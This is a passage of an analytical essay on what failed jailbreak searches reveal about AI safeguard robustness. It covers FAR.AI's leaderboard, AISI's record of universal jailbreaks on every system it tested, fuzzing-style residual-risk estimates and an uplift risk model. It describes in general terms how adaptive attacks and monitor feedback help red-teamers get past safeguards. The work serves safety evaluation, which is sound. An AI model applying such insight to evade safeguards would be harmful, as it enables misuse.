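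The gap matters for FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost of breaking a model varies by more than a hundredfold. The headline costs for Grok and Gemini appear to come from a simpler method that divides total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. The cost model gives higher figures for those two, so the size of the gap depends on the method:

| Method | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Limit for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
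|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | $58 | $278 | $14,200 |
| Cost model, screening first (median domain) | $164 | $393 | $14,200 as published; about $1,100 at $0.41 an attempt |
| Cost model, full test for every candidate (median domain) | $925 | $3,300 | $14,200 |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the most robust in every row, but the size of their lead is much less certain. When every candidate gets the full test, the lead is about 15-fold over Grok and fourfold over Gemini. The last column contains only lower limits, so the real gap could still exceed a hundredfold. FAR.AI warns that its dollar figures compare models under one set of tools and should not be read as absolute prices.

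### Breaks that the grader missed

FAR.AI's grader counted a response as a break only if it passed all three automated checks. To test the grader's accuracy, five members of the red team labelled 600 responses by hand. After rechecking the disagreements, they found that the grader had missed 58 of 246 real breaks (23.6%) and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses.

The miss rate in actual use was probably higher. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, which supplied all 246 real breaks, FAR.AI deliberately labelled roughly equal numbers of responses that the grader had and had not flagged. In a typical search, unflagged responses are far more common. About 28% of the unflagged responses labelled for these two models were real breaks. If that share is typical and the grader flags one response in ten, it misses roughly 70% of real breaks.

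Even a miss rate of 23.6% makes a 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If the grader's misses are random, a jailbreak that works on 80% of requests would appear to work on about 61%, and would have about a 1% chance of passing the final stage. One that works on every request would pass about two times in three. In biology, where the grader missed a third of real breaks, even a perfect jailbreak would pass less than one time in ten.

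FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four models in its main comparison, including the two that were easily jailbroken in other areas. This may be partly because the grader missed successful attacks. Better safeguards are also a plausible explanation, because the models' outer filters blocked most plain biological requests. Any misses can't be entirely random, since the expert's attacks produced ten biological universal jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. More likely, the grader recognises answers to some attacks well and answers to others badly, which would hide certain kinds of jailbreak almost completely.

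The grader's miss rate on the robust models is unknown. FAR.AI checked 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and confirmed no real breaks, so there were none for the grader to miss. The first round of labelling had marked as breaks five GPT-5.5 responses that the grader had not flagged, but reviewers reversed all five labels on a second look. The audit did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5.

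FAR.AI argues that the grader's errors don't affect its comparison of models, because the grader missed breaks at similar rates across them. But it could measure the miss rate for only two models, Gemini (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), which supports comparing those two with each other. The grader's errors matter most for Fable 5, because a few missed breaks could mean that a search recorded as a failure had actually succeeded. The evidence about the grader's performance is also weakest for that model.

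### The attacks that FAR.AI left out

Every attack in both pools was fixed in advance. FAR.AI excluded what it calls dynamic methods, which repeatedly query a model and change the attack based on its responses, because running them against so many requests would have cost too much. It also writes that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The failed searches on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore didn't test the methods that FAR.AI would expect to work best on them.

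FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and limits the cost estimate to someone searching "in this way". It adds that a skilled attacker who learns from what works can probably find far more ways past the safeguards. The technical report says the team did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. That matters more for judging the damage from Grok's jailbreaks than for interpreting the failed attacks on Fable 5.

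Serious red-teamers learn from each attempt, so a statistical method that works only for fixed attacks is of little use to developers. Software testers have spent years on a similar problem.

### Estimating what a software test has not yet found

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it large numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzing campaign that ends without a crash raises the same question as a failed search for jailbreaks. One answer uses a method that, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German naval codes.

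The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 20 of the species turned up only once, the estimated chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20/1,000, or 2%. The idea is that a collector has probably found all the species if each has turned up dozens of times, but probably not if many have turned up only once.

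*STADS* (2018), a framework by the software researcher Marcel Böhme, applies this reasoning to software by treating parts of a program as species. Each test input reaches certain parts of the code, and the tester counts how many parts only one input has reached. The method can thus give an informative answer even if the campaign has found no bugs. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out why the answer limits the risk:

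1. The residual risk is the chance that the next input triggers a bug nobody has found.
2. Triggering a new bug is one way of seeing something new, so the residual risk can't exceed the chance that the next input reveals anything new.
3. One input can reveal several new things at once, so that chance can't exceed the average number of new things per input. Good–Turing estimates this average.

The Good–Turing estimate can be much too high when many new things turn up at once. In Lee and Böhme's example, four parts of a program have each been reached once after 99 inputs, which gives an estimate of 4%. The hundredth input then enters an unexplored region and reaches more than 1,000 new parts. The estimate jumps to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one part no other input had reached. There were three, which gives an estimate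 of 3%. On eight real programs, the typical error of their method was a fifth of Good–Turing's.

Sample size also matters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate when the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. With 1,000 observations, the estimate is guaranteed to be within about 16 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing that it is within one point takes more than 250,000 observations. In practice the estimate is often closer than this worst case, but a thousand attempts are too few to set a firm limit on the probability of a rare event.

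### How learning biases the estimate

Many modern fuzzers choose new inputs based on what earlier ones found. A greybox fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it to generate more. The chance of finding a particular bug therefore rises during the campaign. This causes an error in estimates that assume the source of inputs is fixed, which *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls adaptive bias.

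Suppose a break requires two steps, and a random attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting each step right. Someone who starts afresh every time has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt. Someone who can recognise the first step will find it after about 1,000 attempts, keep it, and work only on the second. Their chance per attempt is then one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than when they began. Yet every attempt so far has failed, and anyone using a method that assumes a fixed success rate would find those failures reassuring.

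Böhme and colleagues found that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't learn consistently and substantially underestimate the risk when applied to fuzzers that do. If an engineer stopped testing when the estimated risk fell below an acceptable level, the true risk might not have fallen that far until the campaign had run orders of magnitude longer. The researchers propose two new classes of estimator that correct for this bias.

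*STADS*, however, had reported that the bias shrank as one campaign went on, and argued that it fades as discoveries slow down. The two findings are compatible, because a bias that eventually disappears can still mislead someone who stops early. The early period is probably the relevant one for jailbreaks, because a red team usually has weeks, and a single insight can lead to new discoveries after a long period without any.

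### Carrying the method over to jailbreaks

The most useful practice to borrow is stating which attackers an estimate covers. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the Good–Turing estimate to attackers whose resources and fuzzer efficiency are similar to the tester's or lower. A developer could attach the same condition to a claim about jailbreaks. For the leaderboard, the limit would cover attackers who assemble fixed attacks from these 67 building blocks no more skilfully than FAR.AI did.

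Red teams could also use their records of partial success, such as how many requests each attack passed, to judge whether they are still making discoveries. If they are still finding new kinds of partial success when they stop searching, they have probably stopped too soon. For Fable 5, the number of attacks that cleared the first stage would be more informative than the number that cleared the last, which was zero.

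Turning such records into a Good–Turing estimate is much harder, because someone has to decide which results are of the same kind. Software testers can treat each part of the code as a kind. For a red team, the estimate reveals little about the model if the kinds are too broad or too narrow. A team that sorts its attempts into "blocked", "refused" and "vague answer" will see each kind many times and estimate a 0% chance of anything new. If it treats every differently worded answer as a new kind, the estimate will be close to 100%.

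*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) makes this objection to fuzzing itself, arguing that if 300 hours of fuzzing find nothing, it is unclear what to believe about the vulnerabilities that remain. Testers often can't tell whether two crashes have the same cause, and their finds are not statistically independent. The paper concludes that fuzzing provides "little to no empirical evidence" about undiscovered flaws. This seems too strong for fuzzing, because estimates based on code coverage don't require matching crashes to causes. It is closer to the truth for jailbreaks, which have no accepted equivalent of code coverage. FAR.AI's correction for near-duplicates measures how many building blocks two attacks share, but attacks with no blocks in common might still exploit the same weakness.

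The corrections for adaptive bias probably don't transfer either. They were developed for programs that choose each input by known rules, while a human red-teamer may change approach after reading a paper or talking to a colleague. The direction of the error does carry over, so a limit that assumes a constant rate is likely to be too low when a red team learns as it goes.

One way around the problem is to treat a whole search as a single observation. Attempts within a team influence each other, but teams that don't communicate can come much closer to being independent. If several comparable teams each spend the same budget and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another such team would succeed is:

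| Teams that failed | Upper limit for the next team |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

This calculation holds regardless of how anyone searched or whether the success rate changed along the way, but it assumes that the next team resembles the others and has no larger budget. By this standard, the leaderboard's expert pool counts as one observation, however many attacks it contains, because they all came from one expert.

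Keeping teams apart can mean finding fewer flaws. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) measures how much the rate of finding bugs varies between independent fuzzing campaigns, and tests a method that splits a campaign into branches at promising points. With the same computing effort, branching found more distinct bugs than independent repeats in 53 of 70 combinations of fuzzer and program. A developer that mainly wants to find and fix jailbreaks may therefore do better to let its red-teamers build on each other's progress. But to measure how likely the next attacker is to succeed, it should keep at least some teams separate and compare how far each got. If one team's best attack worked on six of eight requests and the others' worked on none, the next team's could plausibly work on all eight.

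## Checking the claim against what later searches found

A developer seldom has many separate teams to compare, but the history of other models can provide some of the missing evidence. If systems that withstood one search usually failed in the next, there is reason to start out sceptical of a new claim. The published record is small, but it gives good reason to expect that any given system has a universal jailbreak. The evidence about how much work it takes to find one is more encouraging.

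### AISI's record

The largest record comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which wrote in its December 2025 trends report that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. With these jailbreaks, its testers got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

This is unusually good evidence because it covers every system AISI tried to jailbreak, not just its successes. But the report doesn't give the number of systems. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by then for many purposes, and may have tried to jailbreak only some of them.

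The time its experts needed varied a great deal:

| Target | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another leading model, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber | Often within hours |

The tester only had to find and apply an already public weakness on the first model, but needed a new jailbreak for the second. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the GPT-5.5 figure, and the description for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI.

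UK AISI had also found attacks on ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Davies said his team reported "a number of attacks" in each collaboration and worked with the developer to fix them. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Searches that failed before then could not have used it, so their results may be out of date even if the developer has changed nothing.

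The AI Security Institute's record is a limited guide to what ordinary attackers can do. Its testers are specialists who often get help from the developer, and the hours in the table don't include the years they spent learning the work. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a comparable attack. It also cautions that a model may comply with a harmful request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use.

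### Two searches of GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of two searches producing different results for the same model. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak in any domain, while AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing. AISI does not appear to have published its own account of its testing, so the public evidence for its findings is the developer's summary in the GPT-5.6 system card.

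| | AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Domains with published results | Cyber | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, cyber |
| Method | Experts searching over several rounds | 1,000 random and 500 expert-assembled attacks, all fixed in advance |
| Use of feedback | Live classifier labels, the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording | None, since the attacks could not change |
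| Test of success | Worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits | Worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests |
| Version | Configurations that OpenAI changed between rounds, up to the launch on 9 July | The model as it stood during tests in June and July |
| Result | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None |

The results probably disagree mostly because AISI's testers could adapt their attacks and had far more information than an outsider has. FAR.AI's grader may also have missed some breaks, as it did on other models.

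Another possibility is that FAR.AI tested a better-defended version, with some of OpenAI's fixes for the jailbreaks AISI reported already in place. But AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks, which suggests that the fixes had not removed the underlying weakness. Most likely, universal cyber jailbreaks existed while FAR.AI was searching, and FAR.AI could not find them with its method.

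If so, FAR.AI's failure to break Claude Fable 5 is weaker evidence too. The same attacks failed there, and a method that missed what experts found within hours on one model could easily miss something similar on another. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* fairly describes the attacks that both models withstood as a "systematic, basic set".

The disagreement concerns only cyber misuse. The system card gives no AISI results for biology, so readers can't tell whether AISI's testers searched there and found nothing or didn't search. There is some reason to expect better protection in biology. On test sets of difficult cases, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the biological examples and 80.6% of the cyber ones. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the gap is consistent with AISI's general finding that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biological misuse. A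 developer's report of a failed search in biology therefore doesn't show that its safeguards against cyberattacks would also hold.

Developers also can't count on a jailbreak making the model less useful to the attacker. OpenAI tested this with the best attack from its own automated search. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's cyber skills intact, but some of the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers did reduce the model's ability.

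### Failed searches with a second search to compare

AISI's record covers systems in general, but a reader judging a developer's claim wants to know about systems that one set of red-teamers failed to break and someone else also tested. Four such cases have enough public detail to compare.

| System | Search that failed | Other searches | Had the system changed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype classifiers | Bounty, about 4,720 hours | Public demo, about 3,700 hours | Possibly; the questions certainly had | One universal jailbreak |
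| Anthropic's two-stage classifiers | Bounty, 569,000 attempts | Experts outside the bounty with automated tools; hours not published | No, the same design | Universal jailbreaks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Bounty, over 1,000 hours | Government, private and internal testers, thousands of hours; FAR.AI, 1,500 attacks; Amazon, effort not published | Yes, before its return on 1 July | A narrower bypass, but no universal jailbreak reported |
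| GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI, 1,500 attacks | AISI, several rounds, often hours per jailbreak | Yes, between AISI's rounds | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |

In three of the four cases, someone else found a universal jailbreak, and each of those searches differed from the failed one in more than length. The demo drew different people and gave them faster feedback, the experts outside the bounty had automated tools, and AISI's testers could see inside the safeguards. Changing who searches, or what they can see, seems to matter more than adding hours to a search that has already failed.

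Fable 5 belongs in the table because the bypass that led to its suspension was a failure of its safeguards, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* explains. Anthropic says the bypass was too narrow to count as a universal jailbreak.

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it said it had worked with the government to develop a system that detects and blocks jailbreak attempts with high accuracy. The bounty's 1,000 hours of testing therefore apply to the June version. The new version may well be stronger, since Anthropic built it in response to a known attack, but evidence for that has to come from testing it.

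Several candidates don't qualify for the table. OpenAI's biology bounties have no published outcome. A jailbreak for all the leading models, publicly claimed on 24 July 2026, remains unverified, and counting it would let anyone change the base rate by posting a claim. Academic defences against jailbreaks have a similar history. Many looked strong in their original tests, but stronger attacks later broke them.

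### From the record to a prior

There are two ways to turn this history into a probability, and a reader should be careful not to combine them.

One way to estimate the chance that a universal jailbreak exists is to use AISI's record as the prior and then update on the developer's failed search. Suppose AISI attacked n systems and broke all of them. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that it could break the next system is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is a reasonable minimum for the chance that a universal jailbreak exists, because AISI can only find jailbreaks that exist. The table below applies the formula for a failed search to that prior.

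| Systems attacked, all broken | Prior | After a failed search with a 60% detection probability | After a failed search with a 95% detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 71% | 23% |
| 10 | 92% | 81% | 35% |
| 30 | 97% | 93% | 61% |

The number of systems matters most when the developer's search was good. With a 95% detection probability, the answer ranges from 23% to 61% depending on the number of systems, which AISI hasn't published. AISI could help everyone who uses its record by publishing it, perhaps broken down by year and domain.

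The other way is to look only at systems on which a search had already failed. Another search found a universal jailbreak on three of the four in the table, or 75%. This figure needs no further update for the failed search, because every case was included on the condition that one had failed. With four cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 19% to 99%, which rules out very little. The cases also aren't independent, since two of them involve versions of the same company's classifiers.

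The two figures also measure different things. A prior based on AISI's record is about whether skilled people with good access could find a jailbreak, while the 75% is about whether someone found one and the result became public. A jailbreak could exist for years without being found and made public.

Readers also have to decide which systems are similar enough to count. Capability seems a weak basis for grouping them, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) found little evidence that more capable models are harder to fool. It compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge with how often attacks from a public contest succeeded on them, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation. AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into building, testing and deploying defences.

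FAR.AI's results agree with this. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports that all of FAR.AI's testing produced 448 distinct universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both were leading models, yet far easier to break than the other two. A developer with a good record could reasonably object to a base rate drawn from all leading models, but it would then have to accept one drawn from its own earlier releases. For Anthropic's classifiers, those include the demo and the two-stage design.

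Models whose weights anyone can download don't belong in the group. AISI says they are particularly hard to protect, because users can easily remove the trained refusals and disable monitoring. Including them would raise the base rate but reveal little about a model that runs only on its developer's computers.

### Breaks and failures that stay private

Davies said outsiders struggle to follow what is happening with jailbreaks because the information is scattered among system cards, academic reports and posts on Twitter. Each of these leaves something out. Developers choose what goes into a system card, a paper about a successful attack is easier to publish than one about a failed attack, and a post may show a single harmful reply that nobody could reuse.

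The record most likely makes second searches look more successful than they are. Suppose 20 systems withstand one search and then face another team. Six of them break and 14 hold. If all six breaks become public but only two of the 14 failed searches do, readers will see a success rate of 75% (six of eight), the same as in the table of real cases, although the true rate is 30% (six of 20).

The 75% figure could instead be too low if many breaks are never made public. Criminals have no reason to publish a working jailbreak. OpenAI's bounty terms prohibit entrants from discussing their findings, and the company can fix a break without announcing it. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch, but it does not say how many there were.

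Public evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. AISI's "every system" result avoids this problem for the systems it covers, so it is a better starting point than a collection of news stories. A registry would help in the same way if developers and testers recorded each search with a third party before it began and later reported whether it succeeded. Readers could then count the failed searches that nobody thought worth announcing.

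Developers can also create a selection effect by running several searches and advertising only one that failed. If a universal jailbreak exists and three independent teams each have a 60% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one team fails is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A reader who was 90% confident that such a jailbreak existed, and who believed there had been only one search, would lower that confidence to 78% after learning that it failed. If the reader knew that the developer would have advertised any failure out of three, that confidence should fall only to 88%.

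A reader can guard against this by asking for a list of every search the developer ran or commissioned on that version, with the outcome of each.

### Breaks that developers have fixed

A developer can argue, partly correctly, that old breaks are irrelevant because it has repaired them. A jailbreak found in one version shows that version was breakable, but an attacker can't use it on the next version if the developer has fixed it properly. A base rate built from past breaks may therefore overstate the danger of the system on sale.

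How much a fix helps depends on what other weaknesses remain. In AISI's work on GPT-5.6, testers reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and the testers searched again. They found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. If there had been only one weakness and the first fix had removed it, they should have found none in the second round. So either there were many separate weaknesses, or the fixes blocked particular attacks without removing what made them possible.

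The system card doesn't report how long AISI took in each round, so "often within hours" doesn't show whether the safeguards were improving. If the time rose from two hours in the first round to twenty in the last, the fixes were working even though every round ended in a break, but if it stayed about the same, they were achieving little.

Developers can also call a jailbreak "fixed" after very different amounts of checking. When OpenAI reran its best automated attack after adding protections, it confirmed only that this one attack no longer worked. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI reported the six-hour jailbreak, but AISI could not verify the final fix, according to The Decoder. To learn whether similar jailbreaks remain, testers have to search the repaired system again, free to try new attacks as well as the old one.

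Because developers repair safeguards, a model's name is also not enough to identify the version that people tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which appeared after AISI's pre-launch rounds and FAR.AI's tests, covers updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna and has its own section on safeguards. Applying AISI's successes or FAR.AI's failure to these updated versions requires an argument that the safeguards still behave the same way.

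### Whether rising expert time shows progress

So far the record supports scepticism. The best evidence on the other side is that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a sign of huge strides, but acknowledges that every tested system remains vulnerable to some form of bypass. Both can be true, because jailbreaks still exist but take more effort to find.

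The increase of about 42 times rests on one search time for each model, and search times vary by luck. If two systems are equally hard to break and the chance of success is constant from hour to hour, the probability that the second search takes at least r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r), or about 2.3% for r = 42. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Assuming the same constant chance of success within each search, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to about 1,600.

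AISI gave the pair as an example, and if it chose them because the contrast was striking, luck is a more plausible explanation than one would infer from the 2.3%. It also warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and types of request one measures. But a publicly known weakness was enough to break the first model, whereas the tester had to invent an attack for the second. That difference is hard to attribute to luck, and it fits the companies' work at the time. Several had added monitoring and new safety training, and were putting more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

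The improvement in biology therefore looks real, but the evidence for cyber is much weaker. AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the later model's safeguards as its most robust yet and reports that they block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, but blocking more activity doesn't necessarily make a jailbreak slower to find. Nothing in these times suggests another 40-fold increase. They don't show that the safeguards had stopped improving either, because AISI could see the monitor's reasoning and had attacked OpenAI's models before, which may have helped it.

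Seven hours is also not much time. At $100 an hour, hiring someone with the necessary skill would cost $700, if such a person were willing. The protection comes mainly from the shortage of such people, and it fails if one of them shares the result. The AI Security Institute still sees value in delay, because strong defences on the most capable models can hold back easy, widespread misuse for a time while defenders prepare.

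The rising time experts need to break these systems also suggests that a failed search is better evidence when the testers have succeeded before. Most bounties draw on people whose speed at finding universal jailbreaks nobody has measured, so their failure could be due to a lack of skill as much as to strong safeguards. AISI's testers have a record of success. If such a team broke one system in seven hours, the 1/(1 + r) formula gives it only a 5% chance of spending 133 hours on an equally hard system without breaking it. With four earlier successes averaging seven hours, 31 hours without success would give the same 5%.

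Those 31 hours would be better evidence of improvement than 1,000 hours from unfamiliar testers, provided that the team had the same access as before and did not run out of ideas. Developers could get such evidence by having each team attack both the new system and an older one with known weaknesses. If the team quickly breaks the old system but fails on the new one, that suggests the new one is harder to break, whereas failure on both would mostly reflect the team's limits.

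The Fable 5 launch almost provided such a comparison. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window, but Anthropic's launch post did not say how long the window was. AISI had needed six or seven hours on other models, so failing to find a jailbreak in two hours would be unremarkable. Failing to find one in forty hours would probably mean that Fable 5 was harder to break than those models.

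## Using the result in a risk estimate and keeping it current after release

If someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, a developer also needs to know how much harm would follow and whether the developer could respond in time. Clymer and colleagues show how a hypothetical developer could combine red-team results with other estimates to calculate expected annual harm, then compare it with a limit set in advance.

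The attackers in the example are novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A misuse attempt means one novice trying for more than two weeks to cause large-scale harm by a particular route. The developer has already established that the model could help a novice if it had no safeguards.

### Measuring how much time the safeguards cost

The developer first estimates how long someone would need to get past the safeguards:

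1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers every stage of the route, in the proportions a real attacker would need. They keep the requests from the people building the safeguards.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards).
3. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. Clymer and colleagues call this a safeguard evasion cost curve.
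4. The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would use up the red-teamers' time. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team could not try.
5. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

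Biological requests took AISI's testers far longer than other requests on the same model, so a test set with too many easy requests would make the safeguards look much weaker than they are against the threat in question.

The test also has to account for patching. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests in an afternoon, while a novice who can use only three answers a day might find it patched the next day. The developer therefore patches the test system after every three fulfilled requests. But if the red team finds no jailbreaks to patch, the developer learns nothing about how well patching works. It could find out by leaving a known weakness open in a test copy.

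### The uplift model

Uplift is the extra harm that people cause because the assistant is available. The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time people are willing to spend | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Expert judgement |
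| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per day without safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Extra time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red-team curves |

The chance of success with the safeguards in place, p_post(t), comes from shifting the curve for the unguarded assistant:

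p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a novice makes r requests in r/Q days. With safeguards, the same novice reaches the same point E(r) days later. The developer then calculates the risk with no assistant, the risk with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference:

- R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
- R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt
- U = R_post − R_none

The paper prints p_pre in the first of these three equations, apparently by mistake for p_none, which it defines for the case with no assistant. With p_pre, the uplift could never be above zero, because safeguards can only delay people compared with an assistant without safeguards.

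The shifted curve also needs a lower limit. If evasion takes very long, the calculated p_post can fall below p_none, which would be right only if novices kept trying to evade the safeguards when they could use a textbook instead. A cautious developer would use whichever of the two is higher.

Only one of the seven inputs comes from the red team. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should routinely measure how much more harm users can cause with a model than with conventional tools. Those measurements would make the estimated gap between p_none and p_pre better supported, but the number of attempts and people's willingness to persist would still be largely guesswork. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

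### A worked example

Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the novice gets answers to 60 requests. At three a day, this takes 20 days without safeguards. Suppose also that the time people are willing to keep trying is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 days, so the share still trying after t days is e^(−t/20).

| Time added by the safeguards | Total time | Share who finish | Finishers per 1,000 attempts |
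|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 37% | 368 |
| 10 days | 30 days | 22% | 223 |
| 100 days | 120 days | 0.25% | 2.5 |

Five account bans that each delay a novice by two days would add the 10 days in the second row. The last row depends heavily on the assumption that the share of novices still willing to continue falls exponentially over time. If 1% of novices would never give up, about 1.2% would finish despite the 100-day delay, five times as many as the table shows.

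The developer also needs to keep the red-teamers' curves separate until the end. Suppose half of all novices could evade the safeguards immediately and the other half would need 200 days. The average delay is still 100 days, but 18% finish instead of 0.25%, and nearly all of them are novices who faced no delay.

### What a failed search adds to the estimate

Suppose 30 red-teamers each work for 100 hours and none gets a request answered. Every curve stays at zero and is right-censored at 100 hours, so the developer knows only that each person would have needed more than 100 hours to get the first answer.

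At eight hours a day, 100 hours is 12.5 days. If the developer assumes the safeguards delay novices by only that long, 20% of novices finish, compared with 37% without safeguards. To claim the 100-day delay in the table from observation alone, the developer would need red-teamers who had each failed for 800 hours. Hiring 300 people for 100 hours each would raise the total to 30,000 hours but would not show a 100-day delay.

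Most failed searches produce some partial successes, and these leave even more room for interpretation. Suppose a red-teamer gets six of the 60 requests answered in 60 hours, using a separate jailbreak for each, and then the test ends. The result depends on what would have happened next:

| After the test ends | Hours for all 60 requests | Days added | Share who finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak almost at once | About 60 | 7.5 | 25% |
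| The pace stays the same | 600 | 75 | 0.9% |
| The remaining requests are harder | 1,200 | 150 | 0.02% |

All three futures fit the same 60 hours of data, yet the risk differs more than a thousandfold between them. A developer can choose between them only by making an assumption, such as a constant rate of success. Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious extrapolation if the developer tests only from time to time, but they would prefer it to test continuously so that it never has to extrapolate far.

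### When one person shares a jailbreak

Suppose the safeguards add 100 days for anyone working alone, and then one person publishes a universal jailbreak. The added time disappears for everyone, and the share who finish rises from 0.25% back to 37%, about 150 times as many people.

Even a small chance that someone has shared a working jailbreak can dominate the estimate. A 1% chance more than doubles the average share of people who finish, to 0.61%, and a 10% chance raises it to 3.9%. Once the chance of sharing exceeds about 0.7%, most of the expected harm comes from people who copied a jailbreak, and further lengthening the delay for people working alone does little to reduce the total.

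The uplift model assumes that each attempt is independent. This assumption matters less for expected harm, because averages add up the same way whether people succeed separately or together. But the average has to include the chance of sharing, which red-teamers who work alone don't measure. Sharing also makes harm vary more from year to year. With 1,000 attempts a year and a 1% chance of sharing, the average is about six finishers, but a typical year has two or three and a bad one has 368.

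Another claim in the safety case is that red-teamers are properly motivated, at least as well resourced as individual novices and, on average, more competent. The hypothetical developer hires contractors for their record of evading safeguards, pays them large bonuses for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. It also drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues, although this rule can't identify weak contractors when everybody scores zero.

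These measures support using a red-teamer's curve in place of one novice's, but the chance that a jailbreak is shared depends on everyone who has access to the model. Suppose each of ten red-teamers has a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and each of 5,000 curious users has a 0.1% chance. Each red-teamer is 50 times as likely to succeed as each user, but if everyone searches independently, there is a 60% chance that all ten red-teamers fail and a better than 99% chance that at least one user succeeds.

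Automation weakens the claim further. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had succeeded. It compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

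Anthropic produced this result itself, and outsiders may lack its staff's computing power or knowledge of the classifiers. Still, it shows that hundreds of motivated people had missed better attacks. A similar tool would let a novice search for attacks more effectively than novices otherwise could.

### Whether the developer can react in time

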